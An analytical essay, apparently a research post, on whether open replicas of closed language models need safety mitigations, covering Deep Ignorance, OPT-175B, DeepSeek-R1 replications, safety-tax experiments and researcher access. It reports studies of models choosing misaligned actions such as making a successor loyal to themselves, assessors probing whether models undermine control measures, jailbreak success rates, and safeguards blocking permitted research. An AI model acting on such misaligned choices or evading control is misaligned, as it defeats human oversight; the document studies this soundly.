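This is a good argument for mitigations against offensive text, which OPT-175B often wrote in reply to innocent prompts. It is a weak argument for removing knowledge of pathogens, because people are very unlikely to cause an epidemic by accident. The people who download Deep Ignorance also do not seem to want a safer default. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* page on Hugging Face recently showed 407 downloads for the unfiltered model, 161 for the strongly filtered one and 94 for the weakly filtered one. These numbers are small,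 and most of the users are probably researchers, who need the unfiltered model for comparison.

Pairs are more valuable as scientific controls than as protection. Even if the filtered Deep Ignorance models protect nobody, comparing them with the unfiltered ones can help developers decide how to filter much more capable models, whose unfiltered versions they would never publish. EleutherAI also invited others to look for attacks that undo the filtering, and they can judge an attack by how close it brings the filtered model to the unfiltered one. Whether the published results do more good than harm depends on how people use them, and O'Brien has since planned to use the work as a case study in avoiding safety research that backfires.

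A group that worries about the faithful version can publish only the mitigated one and give the faithful one to approved researchers. Shilov et al. and Jin et al. both have a similar arrangement in mind for their full models. Restricting access this way makes the filter's resistance to further training useful again, because most attackers would have only the mitigated version and would need to overcome that resistance.

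This kind of gate can also admit far fewer recipients than Meta's, since anyone who only needs an open model can use the mitigated version. If each recipient has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the model, as assumed earlier, the chance of a leak is 1% with ten recipients, compared with 49% with Meta's 668. The drawback is that everyone else has to trust ten groups' reports about what the mitigation changed. Those groups could at least check one another's findings, which nobody could do for Moonshot's unfiltered build.

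A group could also publish both versions only for models too weak to be dangerous. Deep Ignorance in effect did this, and its unfiltered version gave attackers nothing new. Its researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half of the standard WMDP-Bio questions correctly, and they note that their models are weaker than other open models of similar size. A group with a dangerous replica could study its filter on pairs of small models and then release only the filtered version of the large one.

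That plan works only if the filter affects large and small models in much the same way, and Pythia gives a reason to doubt that. In its models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, accuracy on arithmetic and trivia questions came to depend on how often the relevant numbers or names had appeared in the training data. Smaller models hardly showed this effect. Removing documents could therefore change a large model much more than a small one, and comparing a single pair of small models would not reveal this.

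Pairs at several sizes would show whether the gap between the two versions widens as the models grow, and they need not be expensive. Judging by their parameter counts, the second copies of Pythia's five smallest models together took about a quarter of the computing needed for one 12-billion-parameter model. But the largest of those five has 1.4 billion parameters, which is below the size at which the pattern appeared, so a group would also have to train some larger pairs.

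## Whether a mitigation makes a replica incomparable

The visible gap between a mitigated replica's score and the original's is the sum of two parts. The *replication error* is the faithful version's score minus the original's, and the *mitigation effect* is the mitigated version's score minus the faithful version's. A paired release lets outsiders measure each part separately, but most replicas come in only one version, so outsiders see only the sum.

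The usual worry is that a mitigation widens this gap, but it can also narrow it, which is harder to notice. Suppose a group copies a closed model that answers 30% of a set of prompts with toxic text. The group's training data contains more forum comments than the original's, so the faithful version gives toxic answers to 40% of the prompts. The group then trains a second version without the worst comments. The scores in this table are invented.

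| Test (invented scores) | Original | Faithful version | Mitigated version | Replication error | Mitigation effect | Visible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies | 30% | 40% | 30% | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Hate speech recognised | 60% | 72% | 65% | +12 | −7 | +5 |
| Reading questions answered correctly | 75% | 70% | 70% | −5 | 0 | −5 |

An outsider who has only the original and the mitigated version sees only the last column. The replica seems to reproduce the original's toxicity exactly, but only because the filter happened to cancel a ten-point difference caused by the extra comments. The outsider would probably also blame the filter for the five points lost on reading questions, though the filter did not cause that loss. Because the two models reach 30% toxicity for different reasons, their toxicity may differ on other prompts or after both are trained further.

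The faithful version, which has no filter, is ten points more toxic than the original, so it would give researchers a worse estimate of how often the original writes abuse than the mitigated version would. If the group trained both versions, it can publish the faithful one's scores without releasing its weights, and readers can then separate the filter's effect from other differences between the replica and the original.

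### Two baselines for GPT-3

The calculation also needs a score for the original, and a closed model can have more than one. The developer's paper gives scores for the weights the developer tested, but the service that customers use may have changed since.

Zhang and colleagues used both kinds of baseline for OPT-175B, Meta's replica of GPT-3. On 16 standard language tests, they compared its scores mainly with those in OpenAI's 2020 paper. That paper did not cover the bias and toxicity tests they wanted to run, so for those they tested Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model in OpenAI's API, which by then had been running for almost two years.

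The two baselines sometimes differed. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension test, Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce OpenAI's published result with Davinci. They took this as a sign that OpenAI had run the test differently, but they could not rule out a change in the model, which would have produced the same mismatch. Outsiders can no longer determine which explanation is right because the original GPT-3 is offline.

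### OPT-175B's scores on hate speech, bias and toxicity

| Test | Davinci | OPT-175B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising hate speech, no examples in the prompt (F1) | .628 | .667 | Higher |
| The same, one example | .616 | .713 | Higher |
| The same, several examples, answer yes or no | .354 | .759 | Higher |
| The same, several examples, answer yes, no or neither | .672 | .812 | Higher |
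| CrowS-Pairs, preference for stereotypes | 67.2 | 69.5 | Lower |
| StereoSet, preference for stereotypes | 60.8 | 59.9 | Lower |
| StereoSet, combined score | 60.8 | 60.0 | Higher |

The hate-speech test asks a model whether a statement is racist or sexist. Its score, F1, combines precision *P*, the share of flagged statements that really are hateful, with recall *R*, the share of hateful statements that the model flags:

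F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A perfect model scores 1. CrowS-Pairs presents pairs of sentences, one expressing a stereotype about a group and one going against it, and measures the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotype. A model with no preference would score 50. StereoSet measures a similar preference, then combines it with a score for general language ability so that a model can't do well by choosing at random.

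To measure toxicity, Zhang and colleagues had OPT-175B continue each of 10,000 prompts 25 times. It wrote toxic text more often than Davinci or PaLM, a large Google model. All three did so more often when the prompt was more toxic.

Zhang and colleagues suggested two reasons for the gap in recognising hate speech. The API might contain safety controls that the GPT-3 of 2020 lacked, or OPT-175B might have learned to recognise it from the Reddit threads they suspected had made the model more toxic. They thought differences in training data had probably raised OPT-175B's CrowS-Pairs score as well.

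If the Reddit threads caused the gap, it is an ordinary replication error. If safety controls caused it, Meta had compared an unmitigated replica with a mitigated original. The gap then has a different second part:

OPT-175B − Davinci = (OPT-175B − GPT-3's weights) + (GPT-3's weights − Davinci)

The last bracketed term is the effect of OpenAI's own mitigations with the sign reversed. Only OpenAI could have measured it. Zhang and colleagues did not test either explanation.

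The scores are some reason to doubt that safety controls caused the largest difference, .405. Davinci's F1 fell from .616 to .354 when the prompt held several examples instead of one and asked for a yes or no, but it was .672 when the model could also answer "neither". Both prompts presumably contained racist and sexist statements, so a control that reacted to such text should have lowered both scores. Davinci may have handled one wording badly. If so, the gaps of .039 to .140 in the other three settings are a better measure of how much the models differed.

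The bias tests are even harder to interpret. OPT-175B preferred the stereotype more often than Davinci in seven of the nine CrowS-Pairs categories, tied with it on disability and did better on religion. But on StereoSet, OPT-175B was slightly less stereotyped overall. The two tests measure nearly the same thing and their results point in opposite directions, so a difference of a point or two on either is weak evidence about how faithful a replica is.

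### How faithful OPT-175B was

OPT-175B was closer to GPT-3 in general language ability. It matched GPT-3 in size, design and amount of training (300 billion tokens), although Meta's dataset held only about 180 billion tokens, so the model must have trained on much of it more than once. Zhang and colleagues reported that, with no examples in the prompt, it roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 standard tests and fell short on three. On the other three, both models' scores varied unpredictably with model size, probably because the tests were small (one had only 56 questions).

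OPT's average scores also looked much like GPT-3's, but they left out two tests: MultiRC, on which OPT-175B did consistently worse, and a vocabulary test on which the OPT models always did better. Zhang and colleagues excluded them because each seemed to favour one family of models. That makes sense in a summary of overall ability, but it makes the averages less useful for judging fidelity, since readers comparing a copy with the original are most interested in the differences.

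So OPT-175B reproduced GPT-3's general ability fairly well, but it reproduced GPT-3's toxicity poorly, or at least was not shown to reproduce it well. Mitigating toxicity would mostly have changed behaviour that already differed from the baseline, so leaving the mitigations out did little to keep that behaviour comparable. Removing the Reddit threads might even have brought OPT-175B closer to Davinci, though it might also have weakened the model's skill at recognising hate speech, if that skill came from the same threads. Zhang and colleagues noted that this familiarity with toxic language may or may not be desirable, depending on the application; a moderation tool, for example, needs it more than a chatbot does.

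Fidelity was a better reason to leave out instruction and refusal training. OPT-175B tended to respond to a direct instruction by writing an imaginary dialogue that began with it, instead of carrying it out. The GPT-3 of 2020 was also a base model, so training the replica to follow or decline requests would have made it less like GPT-3 and made the scores in OpenAI's 2020 paper a much worse baseline.

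### DeepSeek-R1, an original with safety training

Unlike GPT-2 and GPT-3, most newer originals have had safety training, which a faithful copy has to include. The clearest example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It is a *reasoning model*, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. DeepSeek published the weights but withheld the training data and many of the settings, and many groups set out to reproduce the training.

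*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company began with a separate model, R1-Zero. It took a base model and rewarded it when a program could confirm that its answer to a maths or coding problem was right. There was no safety training. R1 itself then went through four stages:

1. DeepSeek trained the same base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. It rewarded the model for correct answers, as it had with R1-Zero.
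3. It used the result to produce about 600,000 worked solutions, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and factual questions, and trained the base model on all of them.
4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless replies as well as correct reasoning.

To reward harmlessness, DeepSeek trained a separate model on data from 106,000 prompts to judge whether a response was safe, including its reasoning as well as its final answer. DeepSeek used rewards based on such judgments only in the last 400 steps. It had seen training against a judge go wrong in one run, where the reward for helpfulness kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests.

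R1's weights gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time on DeepSeek's own set of 1,120 safety questions. DeepSeek's public service adds a keyword list and a second model that reviews suspicious conversations. These safeguards cut unsafe answers to 8.5% and raised plain refusals from 5.6% to 27.3%. A group that copied R1 and used the service as its baseline would think its replica refused far too rarely, and might train it to refuse about five times as often as R1's weights do. DeepSeek published figures with and without these safeguards, but Zhang and colleagues had no such figures for Davinci.

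### What the R1 replications copied

The best-known replication is Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), which divided the work into three steps: copy the small models that DeepSeek published alongside R1, copy R1-Zero, and show the whole path from a base model to a reasoning model. Hugging Face completed the first step in May 2025, and a year later the project's page listed no further milestones.

DeepSeek made its small models by *distillation*, which means training a small model on a larger one's output. Hugging Face did the same with 350,000 worked solutions that R1 wrote to problems in maths, coding and science. It then tested its replica, OpenR1-Distill-7B, against DeepSeek's model of the same size. The last column gives the scores DeepSeek reported for its own model.

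| Test | OpenR1-Distill-7B | DeepSeek's model, tested by Hugging Face | DeepSeek's model, as DeepSeek reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths competition (AIME 2024) | 52.7 | 51.3 | 55.5 |
| Maths problems (MATH-500) | 89.0 | 93.5 | 92.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 52.8 | 52.4 | 49.1 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 39.4 | 37.4 | 37.6 |

On the maths competition, the replica is 1.4 points better than the original or 2.8 points worse, depending on who tested the original. The last two columns describe the same weights, so the differences between them come only from how each group ran the test. The gap is larger for DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled model, which scored 63.0 on the same competition in Hugging Face's test and 70.0 in DeepSeek's. Hugging Face thinks the number of answers sampled per problem probably explains the discrepancies, because DeepSeek did not specify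 it for each test. A mitigation effect of a few points would be impossible to detect unless one group tested both models in the same way.

Hugging Face's plan does not mention harmlessness. This omission is defensible for the first step, which copies DeepSeek's small models. DeepSeek trained those models without reinforcement learning, using only the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, which it had prepared before the final round that rewarded harmlessness. The small models therefore never had a harmlessness stage, and a faithful copy doesn't need one. Hugging Face did leave out the 200,000 examples of tasks other than reasoning. Some of those may have been refusals, but outsiders cannot check because DeepSeek did not publish them. The omission is harder to defend for the third step, because a copy of the finished R1 would need some version of the final round.

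Other groups made similar choices. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the replications published by that May. It lists eight training sets besides DeepSeek's own, nearly all made of maths, code and science problems. Only one, from the AM project, also contains tasks that do not require reasoning. The survey treats safety as a direction for future work, not as a part of R1 that these groups had reproduced.

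There is a practical reason for this. A short program can check the answer to a maths problem, but checking for harmlessness requires a trained judge and many thousands of labelled examples. The cost of computing was probably a smaller obstacle. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $82,000, assuming a rental price of two dollars per processor-hour. That figure includes the final round but not the preparation of the examples, the base model or R1-Zero.

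One measurement suggests that the replications are about as unsafe as the small models they resemble. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenThinker-7B, which the OpenThoughts project trained on reasoning examples from R1. OpenThinker-7B gave harmful answers to 43% of the requests in the JailbreakBench test, compared with 45% for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. On a second test, the figures were 28% and 29%.

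Whether fidelity calls for safety training therefore depends on which of DeepSeek's models a group is copying.

| Original | Safety training in the weights | What a faithful copy needs |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | None | None |
| The small distilled models | No harmlessness stage, though the data may include refusals | A similar mix of data |
| R1 | A final round that partly rewarded harmlessness | A similar final round |

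A group that copies R1 but stops after the reasoning stages produces a less faithful replica, and probably a less safe one. It can reasonably answer that it only wanted to test whether DeepSeek's method produces good reasoning. Many of these projects had that aim, which didn't require a harmlessness stage. But then leaving out safety training was a limit on the project's scope, and the group can't defend publishing an unmitigated model by saying that fidelity to R1 required it.

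A replica would also depart from the original if it overdid the final round of training. If it refuses much more often than R1, it has a mitigation that R1 lacked, even though both had safety training.

### What safety training costs a reasoning model

People who replicate R1 mostly compare scores in maths, science and programming, so they need to know whether safety training lowers those scores. Researchers call such a loss a *safety tax*. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a training method meant to avoid it, measures the mitigation effect for reasoning only, by comparing performance before and after safety training.

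Similar losses appeared in ordinary chat models before reasoning models existed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which training on people's preferences made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. Merging models, which usually means averaging their weights, was the best remedy in that work, but it did not eliminate the losses.

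In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on examples written by R1. They trained it further with five passes over 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe replies. In one version of the experiment, the replies came from SafeChain, a public dataset in which the model reasons at length before responding. In the other, called DirectRefusal, every reply had a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal.

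| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| With SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |
| With DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model almost completely safe on this test but left it worse at all three reasoning tests than before it was trained to reason. The training took ten minutes on eight processors, so even a small amount of mitigation training can ruin a comparison on abilities it was never meant to change. A model that has practised giving a brief thought and a fixed reply a few thousand times may well start to cut its reasoning short on other tasks.

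SafeChain's cost is less certain. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the scores are consistent with one attempt at each. With accuracy *p* on *n* problems, the standard error of such a score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A score of 40% on 30 problems has a standard error of about nine points, so the fall to 30%, a difference of three problems, could easily be chance. The fall of 4.2 points on MATH-500 is stronger evidence because that test has 500 problems. All three scores fell, which also makes a real loss likely, but its size is uncertain. These doubts don't apply to the collapse under DirectRefusal.

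Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other 32-billion-parameter models, testing their reasoning only on GPQA. DeepSeek's distilled model lost about one point after training on SafeChain, from 55.6% to 54.5%, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The third model, LIMO, lost eight points and became no safer. Huang and colleagues guessed that DeepSeek's model lost so little because a related model had written the SafeChain replies, so the text resembled its own. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) develops this idea, arguing that safety examples should be rewritten in the style of the model being trained on them.

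That cannot be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues found large losses with SafeChain on DeepSeek's own smaller models. They used the full dataset of about 50,000 examples and added reasoning problems to protect the models' abilities. Across three of DeepSeek's distilled models and OpenThinker-7B, accuracy still fell by 13 to 25 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and by 9 to 15 points on MATH-500.

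Li and colleagues' own method, SafeReAct, reduced performance much less. They suspected that reasoning training hides a model's earlier tendency to refuse harmful requests but does not erase it. To test this, they switched off the parts of the network that were most active on reasoning problems. The models became safer, whereas switching off random parts made no difference. They then trained the full models so that their internal calculations on harmful requests resembled those of the cut-down versions, while their calculations on maths problems stayed the same.

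Harmful answers on JailbreakBench fell to 0% or 1% in all four models, and accuracy on the two maths tests dropped by at most two points. This is strong evidence against Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the trade-off seems unavoidable.

But Li and colleagues protected maths during training and then tested maths, so the result is only weak evidence of how the training affected history or translation. When they applied the method to a medical model and protected medical reasoning, the model's score on a medical exam fell by three points. The results also depend on a setting that controls the method's strength. For one of the models, the setting they chose gave 91% on GSM8K and the three others they tried gave 86% to 88%, compared with 92% before the training. Someone who applied the method to a new replica could lose more than two points before finding a good setting.

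A safety mitigation can lower a model's score without removing an ability. DeepSeek found that R1 answered 63.7% of questions correctly on a Chinese test of factual knowledge, but would have scored over 70% without its safety training. The main reason was that R1 refused some questions, which the test counts as failures even though R1 may have been able to answer them. A replicator can check for this by counting refusals separately from wrong answers.

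These experiments do not give a single figure for how much safety training lowers a model's scores. Training on the same dataset lowered one model's score by one point and another's by 25, on different tests and with different amounts of training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together and not assuming that a loss is inevitable. For a replica, that means running the full set of comparison tests on the weights from before and after safety training. Both sets of weights already exist, so this takes little extra work.

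### Which comparisons survive

Each kind of mitigation affects some comparisons with the original and leaves others largely intact.

| Mitigation | Still comparable with the original | No longer comparable |
|---|---|---|
| A filter program or licence around the weights | Everything, if researchers test without the filter | Nothing |
| Removing one dangerous subject from the training data | Probably general ability | Knowledge of that subject |
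| Removing toxic text from the training data | Perhaps general ability | Toxicity, bias and probably the recognition of hate speech |
| Refusal training that the original lacked | Everything, on weights saved beforehand | Replies to harmful requests, and reasoning unless the builders have measured the loss |
| Safety training like the original's | The finished original | The original before its safety training |

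The entry for toxic text is the least certain. It rests mainly on what Zhang and colleagues suspected about the Reddit threads in OPT-175B's training data, and they never trained a version without those threads. Deep Ignorance provides better evidence on dangerous subjects.

Whether a small mitigation effect matters also depends on the size of the replication error. The Deep Ignorance filters changed the average score on general tests by less than two points, while GPT-J, which had no mitigation, differed from GPT-3 Curie by 14 points on two-digit subtraction. A builder who accepts differences that large cannot reasonably object that a narrow filter would make the replica incomparable on general ability. The objection is stronger for a very close copy such as OpenR1-Distill-7B, which scored within about two points of its original on three of four tests when Hugging Face tested both. Such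 a copy would no longer match its original closely after DirectRefusal, but it might after a method as mild as SafeReAct.

Builders can partly restore comparability by also publishing the faithful version's scores. If a filter lowers accuracy on a test by three points, a reader can add the three points back before comparing the replica with the original. This works only for average scores on tests the builders ran. It doesn't show which individual answers changed, and anyone who creates a new test later would need the faithful weights or the builders' help to run the test on them.

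## Which safety research needs the faithful version

A researcher needs a model without a given mitigation only if that mitigation changes what they want to measure. Some safety research requires access to a large trained model, as EleutherAI argued when it defended its replicas, but much of it would work just as well on a replica that refuses to help with fraud or was trained without virology data.

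### Studies that can use any open weights

Language models store facts in their weights, and researchers want to find and correct particular ones. Meng and colleagues (2022) tried this on EleutherAI's GPT-J and the full-size GPT-2 in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They garbled the subject of a sentence, then restored the model's internal calculations one at a time to see which brought back the right answer.

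They then changed individual facts with a method called ROME (Rank One Model Editing). ROME treats a matrix of weights *W* as a lookup table, in which a list of numbers *k* that represents a subject, such as Emmanuel Macron, retrieves another list that represents what the model knows about it. To make the model complete "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "England", ROME works out the list *v* that would produce this answer and adds a matrix Δ to the weights so that

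(*W* + Δ)*k* ≈ *v*

Δ is a very simple matrix, so the edit has little effect on other subjects. Ordinary fine-tuning also taught GPT-J the new facts, but the model then gave wrong answers to nearly 90% of prompts about similar subjects. ROME mostly avoided these errors, and its edits still worked when prompts were reworded.

Edits worked best in the middle layers of the network, where the first experiment had located the facts, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts were there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested this claim on 652 facts in GPT-J. If the claim were right, edits to a layer should work best for the facts that the first kind of experiment locates there. At the layer ROME normally edits, the correlation between edit success and how strongly the experiment located a fact there was slightly negative (−0.13). ROME also scored above 96% at every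 layer tested except the last, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where a model keeps a fact.

Both groups needed GPT-J's weights, and the second group could correct the first because it had the same weights. Neither group needed GPT-J to lack safety mitigations, since a version trained without text on pathogens would still have been able to recall ordinary facts, such as who was president of France.

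### Studies that need unfiltered training data

Language models can repeat parts of their training data word for word, including people's phone numbers. Researchers have to know what the training data contained to measure this properly. That is one reason GPT-Neo and Pythia, which EleutherAI trained on the public Pile, are the models researchers use most to study such repetition, according to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024).

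Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tested GPT-Neo models of four sizes, the largest being GPT-J, on about 500,000 passages from the Pile. They gave each model all but the last 50 tokens of a passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model's most likely continuation matched those tokens exactly. The 1.3-billion-parameter model completed 40% of the passages, while a GPT-2 model of similar size completed about 6%. GPT-2 models were trained on different web pages, so Carlini and colleagues used them to estimate how many passages a model could complete without having memorised them.

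Every tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points to the share of passages completed. GPT-J also completed more passages when given longer prompts, rising from 33% after 50 tokens of context to 65% after 450. These percentages are much higher than they would be for ordinary text, because Carlini and colleagues deliberately included many passages that are repeated in the Pile. They estimated that GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of the whole Pile.

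Removing virology from the training data would hardly have affected this experiment, but removing duplicates would have spoiled it. In a separate test, a model trained without duplicates memorised 1.2% of the passages that had originally appeared fewer than 35 times, compared with 3.6% for a model trained on the original data.

Researchers who test a new mitigation also need a model that still has the problem it is meant to fix. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) describes a filter that stops a model from writing any ten-token sequence that occurs at least ten times in its training data. The filter needs a list of those sequences, so the researchers could not test it on models whose training data is secret and used GPT-Neo instead. Where GPT-Neo would otherwise have copied a passage, the filter made the output less similar to the original,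 and it changed little elsewhere. But a model with the filter can still produce a close paraphrase or a copy with small changes.

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. Testing it requires a model that has the knowledge and an untreated copy for comparison, such as the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model that EleutherAI published. The knowledge can be harmless. Shilov and colleagues used ordinary biology from Wikipedia, although methods that work on harmless facts may work less well on expert knowledge of pathogens.

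Training data about AI may also influence how a model behaves. Much of it describes systems that deceive their makers or resist being switched off, and a model trained on it might do the same when told that it is an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

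The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the article-based questions, but not those in the textbook-based questions.

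| Training data | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that bad ones do harm. Adding bad examples made only a six-point difference on the article questions and none on the textbook questions. Filtering had a larger effect, but the filter removed neutral writing about AI along with the alarming kind. The models also chose between two written options, which is very different from acting badly during a real task.

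Tice and colleagues needed a model that had learned from ordinary writing about AI, and they saved money by starting from EleutherAI's unfiltered Deep Ignorance model. Each full training run took about 20,000 processor-hours, or $40,000 at two dollars an hour. This is a good example of a published unmitigated model helping later safety research, but O'Brien worked on both projects, so the team could presumably have got the weights without a public release.

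The study also didn't need text about pathogens. If EleutherAI had published only a model with that text removed, Tice and colleagues could have removed it from their other three training sets too and still made a fair comparison. Most of these studies need only training data that is unfiltered on one subject, not a replica with no mitigations.

### Studies that need the weights from before refusal training

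Tice and colleagues also gave all four models the same further training, on 2.15 million conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. Both sets included safety examples. After this training, when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model with added good examples.

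The model with added bad examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, although it had done worse before the later training. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on more examples of bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier to remove later. Anyone with only the finished models would have concluded that stories about dangerous AI make models safer, and missed the opposite effect in the base models.

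Refusals can also hide what a model can do, as they did in DeepSeek's factual test of R1. Evaluators therefore prefer a *helpful-only* model, one trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that such a model gives a better idea of the most harm a system could do if its safeguards failed.

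Researchers can often train the refusals out of an open replica themselves, which is enough if they only need the model to answer. Research on refusal training itself needs the original base model, and training refusals away does not restore it. For that research, the builders have to publish the weights they saved before refusal training.

### What researchers used OPT-175B for

Meta gave researchers an unmitigated replica partly so that they could study its harms. In July 2022, Meta AI listed eleven kinds of project that people had proposed. At most two concerned safety: moderating online platforms and "bias analysis in survey interview research". The second may well have been about bias in surveys rather than in the model. An interpretability project planned to use language to explain other kinds of model. None of the eleven mentioned misuse, refusals or dangerous abilities.

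The list does not show how many applicants were working on each subject. Meta named no publications from the programme, but few could have been finished because the model had been available for less than three months. Still, the list provides little evidence that researchers wanted OPT-175B mainly for safety research or needed it without mitigations.

Some researchers with a clear use for OPT-175B went without it. Carlini and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, reported that they could not access it and instead tested the public OPT models, which had up to 66 billion parameters. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) used no OPT model larger than 6.7 billion parameters and ran most of its main experiments on Pythia. It notes that outsiders do not fully know what data the OPT models were trained on. For research on memorisation, a small model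 with public training data was more useful than a full-size copy of GPT-3 without public training data.

### What developers offer outside researchers

Researchers studying a current model would usually learn more from the model itself than from a replica. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With *black-box* access, evaluators send text and read the replies, possibly from a helpful-only version. *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, such as the probability of each token, and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. *White-box* access gives evaluators all the internal calculations. A developer can provide any of these from its own servers without handing over the weights.

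Researchers can therefore use helpful-only API access instead of an unmitigated replica to measure dangerous abilities, but not to edit facts in a model, which requires white-box access, or to measure memorisation, which requires the training data. *Structured Access for Third Party Research* reports that some researchers had dropped projects because they could not get suitable access, and that others could draw only limited conclusions because they knew too little about how the developer had trained the model. It also found that sending prompts and reading replies was enough for many current evaluations.

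Evaluators also get little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to allow at least 20 working days for most outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. A week is long enough to run existing tests but not to design many new ones.

Few outsiders get helpful-only models. In mid-2026, the forum post *Model access for third-parties* argued that safety researchers outside the companies should have the same access as employees. Its author had not heard any of them complain that refusals were blocking their work, but several replied that this was happening. One said that cybersecurity safeguards had been "a huge issue" for research on controlling AI systems. Another, who did strategy research, said Anthropic's Fable had blocked them fairly often within days.

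In the same discussion, someone recalled that OpenAI had given the GPT-4 base model to almost any outsider who asked, but that companies were much more reluctant to share helpful-only models. Their reluctance makes sense, since a base model is awkward to use, while a helpful-only model is convenient for both researchers and criminals. In one exception, METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards before release.

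Most researchers can get only discounted access to the ordinary product. OpenAI subsidises API use for research on responsible deployment and the risks of AI. Anthropic typically gave safety researchers $1,000 in credits and applied its standard usage rules, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). Such access is enough to test how the product behaves, but it leaves the mitigations in place.

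Specialists can apply for access with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers approved biologists more detailed answers on subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses, but still blocks help with weapons. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* describes an invitation-only programme with more permissive models for security teams, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that vetted defenders received a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails. Like Anthropic's programmes for Mythos, these are meant to let people use the model for biology or security. Some participants may also learn about its risks, but they cannot inspect its internals.

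A few organisations now work inside AI companies. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to its internal systems in October 2026. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would send assessors to the company.

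Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six of the group's staff to spend four months looking for signs that OpenAI's models try to undermine the measures meant to control them. They will study the models during training, in tests and while OpenAI's own staff use them. No replica, however faithful, could answer these questions, because they concern OpenAI's own training methods and what its models do inside the company.

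OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics found the programme much narrower. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

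Apollo may publish the conditions and limits of its access, so readers will know what it could not examine. But other researchers cannot repeat its experiments, as they could with a public replica. Anthropic's fellowship programme has funded and mentored more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from it, but the programme is for questions that Anthropic considers a priority.

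### Restoring knowledge and using small replicas

A group could also publish only a filtered replica and let trusted researchers train the missing knowledge back into it on secure machines. The researchers could test unlearning on the resulting model, but it would be a poor substitute for an unfiltered one. If filtering makes the knowledge hard for attackers to restore, as it partly did in Deep Ignorance, it also makes the knowledge hard for researchers to restore. And because the knowledge would be added at the end, researchers couldn't use the model to study how that knowledge is acquired during ordinary training.

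Tendencies may be easier to restore than knowledge. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their good examples by adding them only in the last tenth of training. If bad examples work the same way, a researcher could take a replica trained without most discussion of AI and add that discussion late in training. But their experiment doesn't show that this would recreate the unfiltered model's behaviour.

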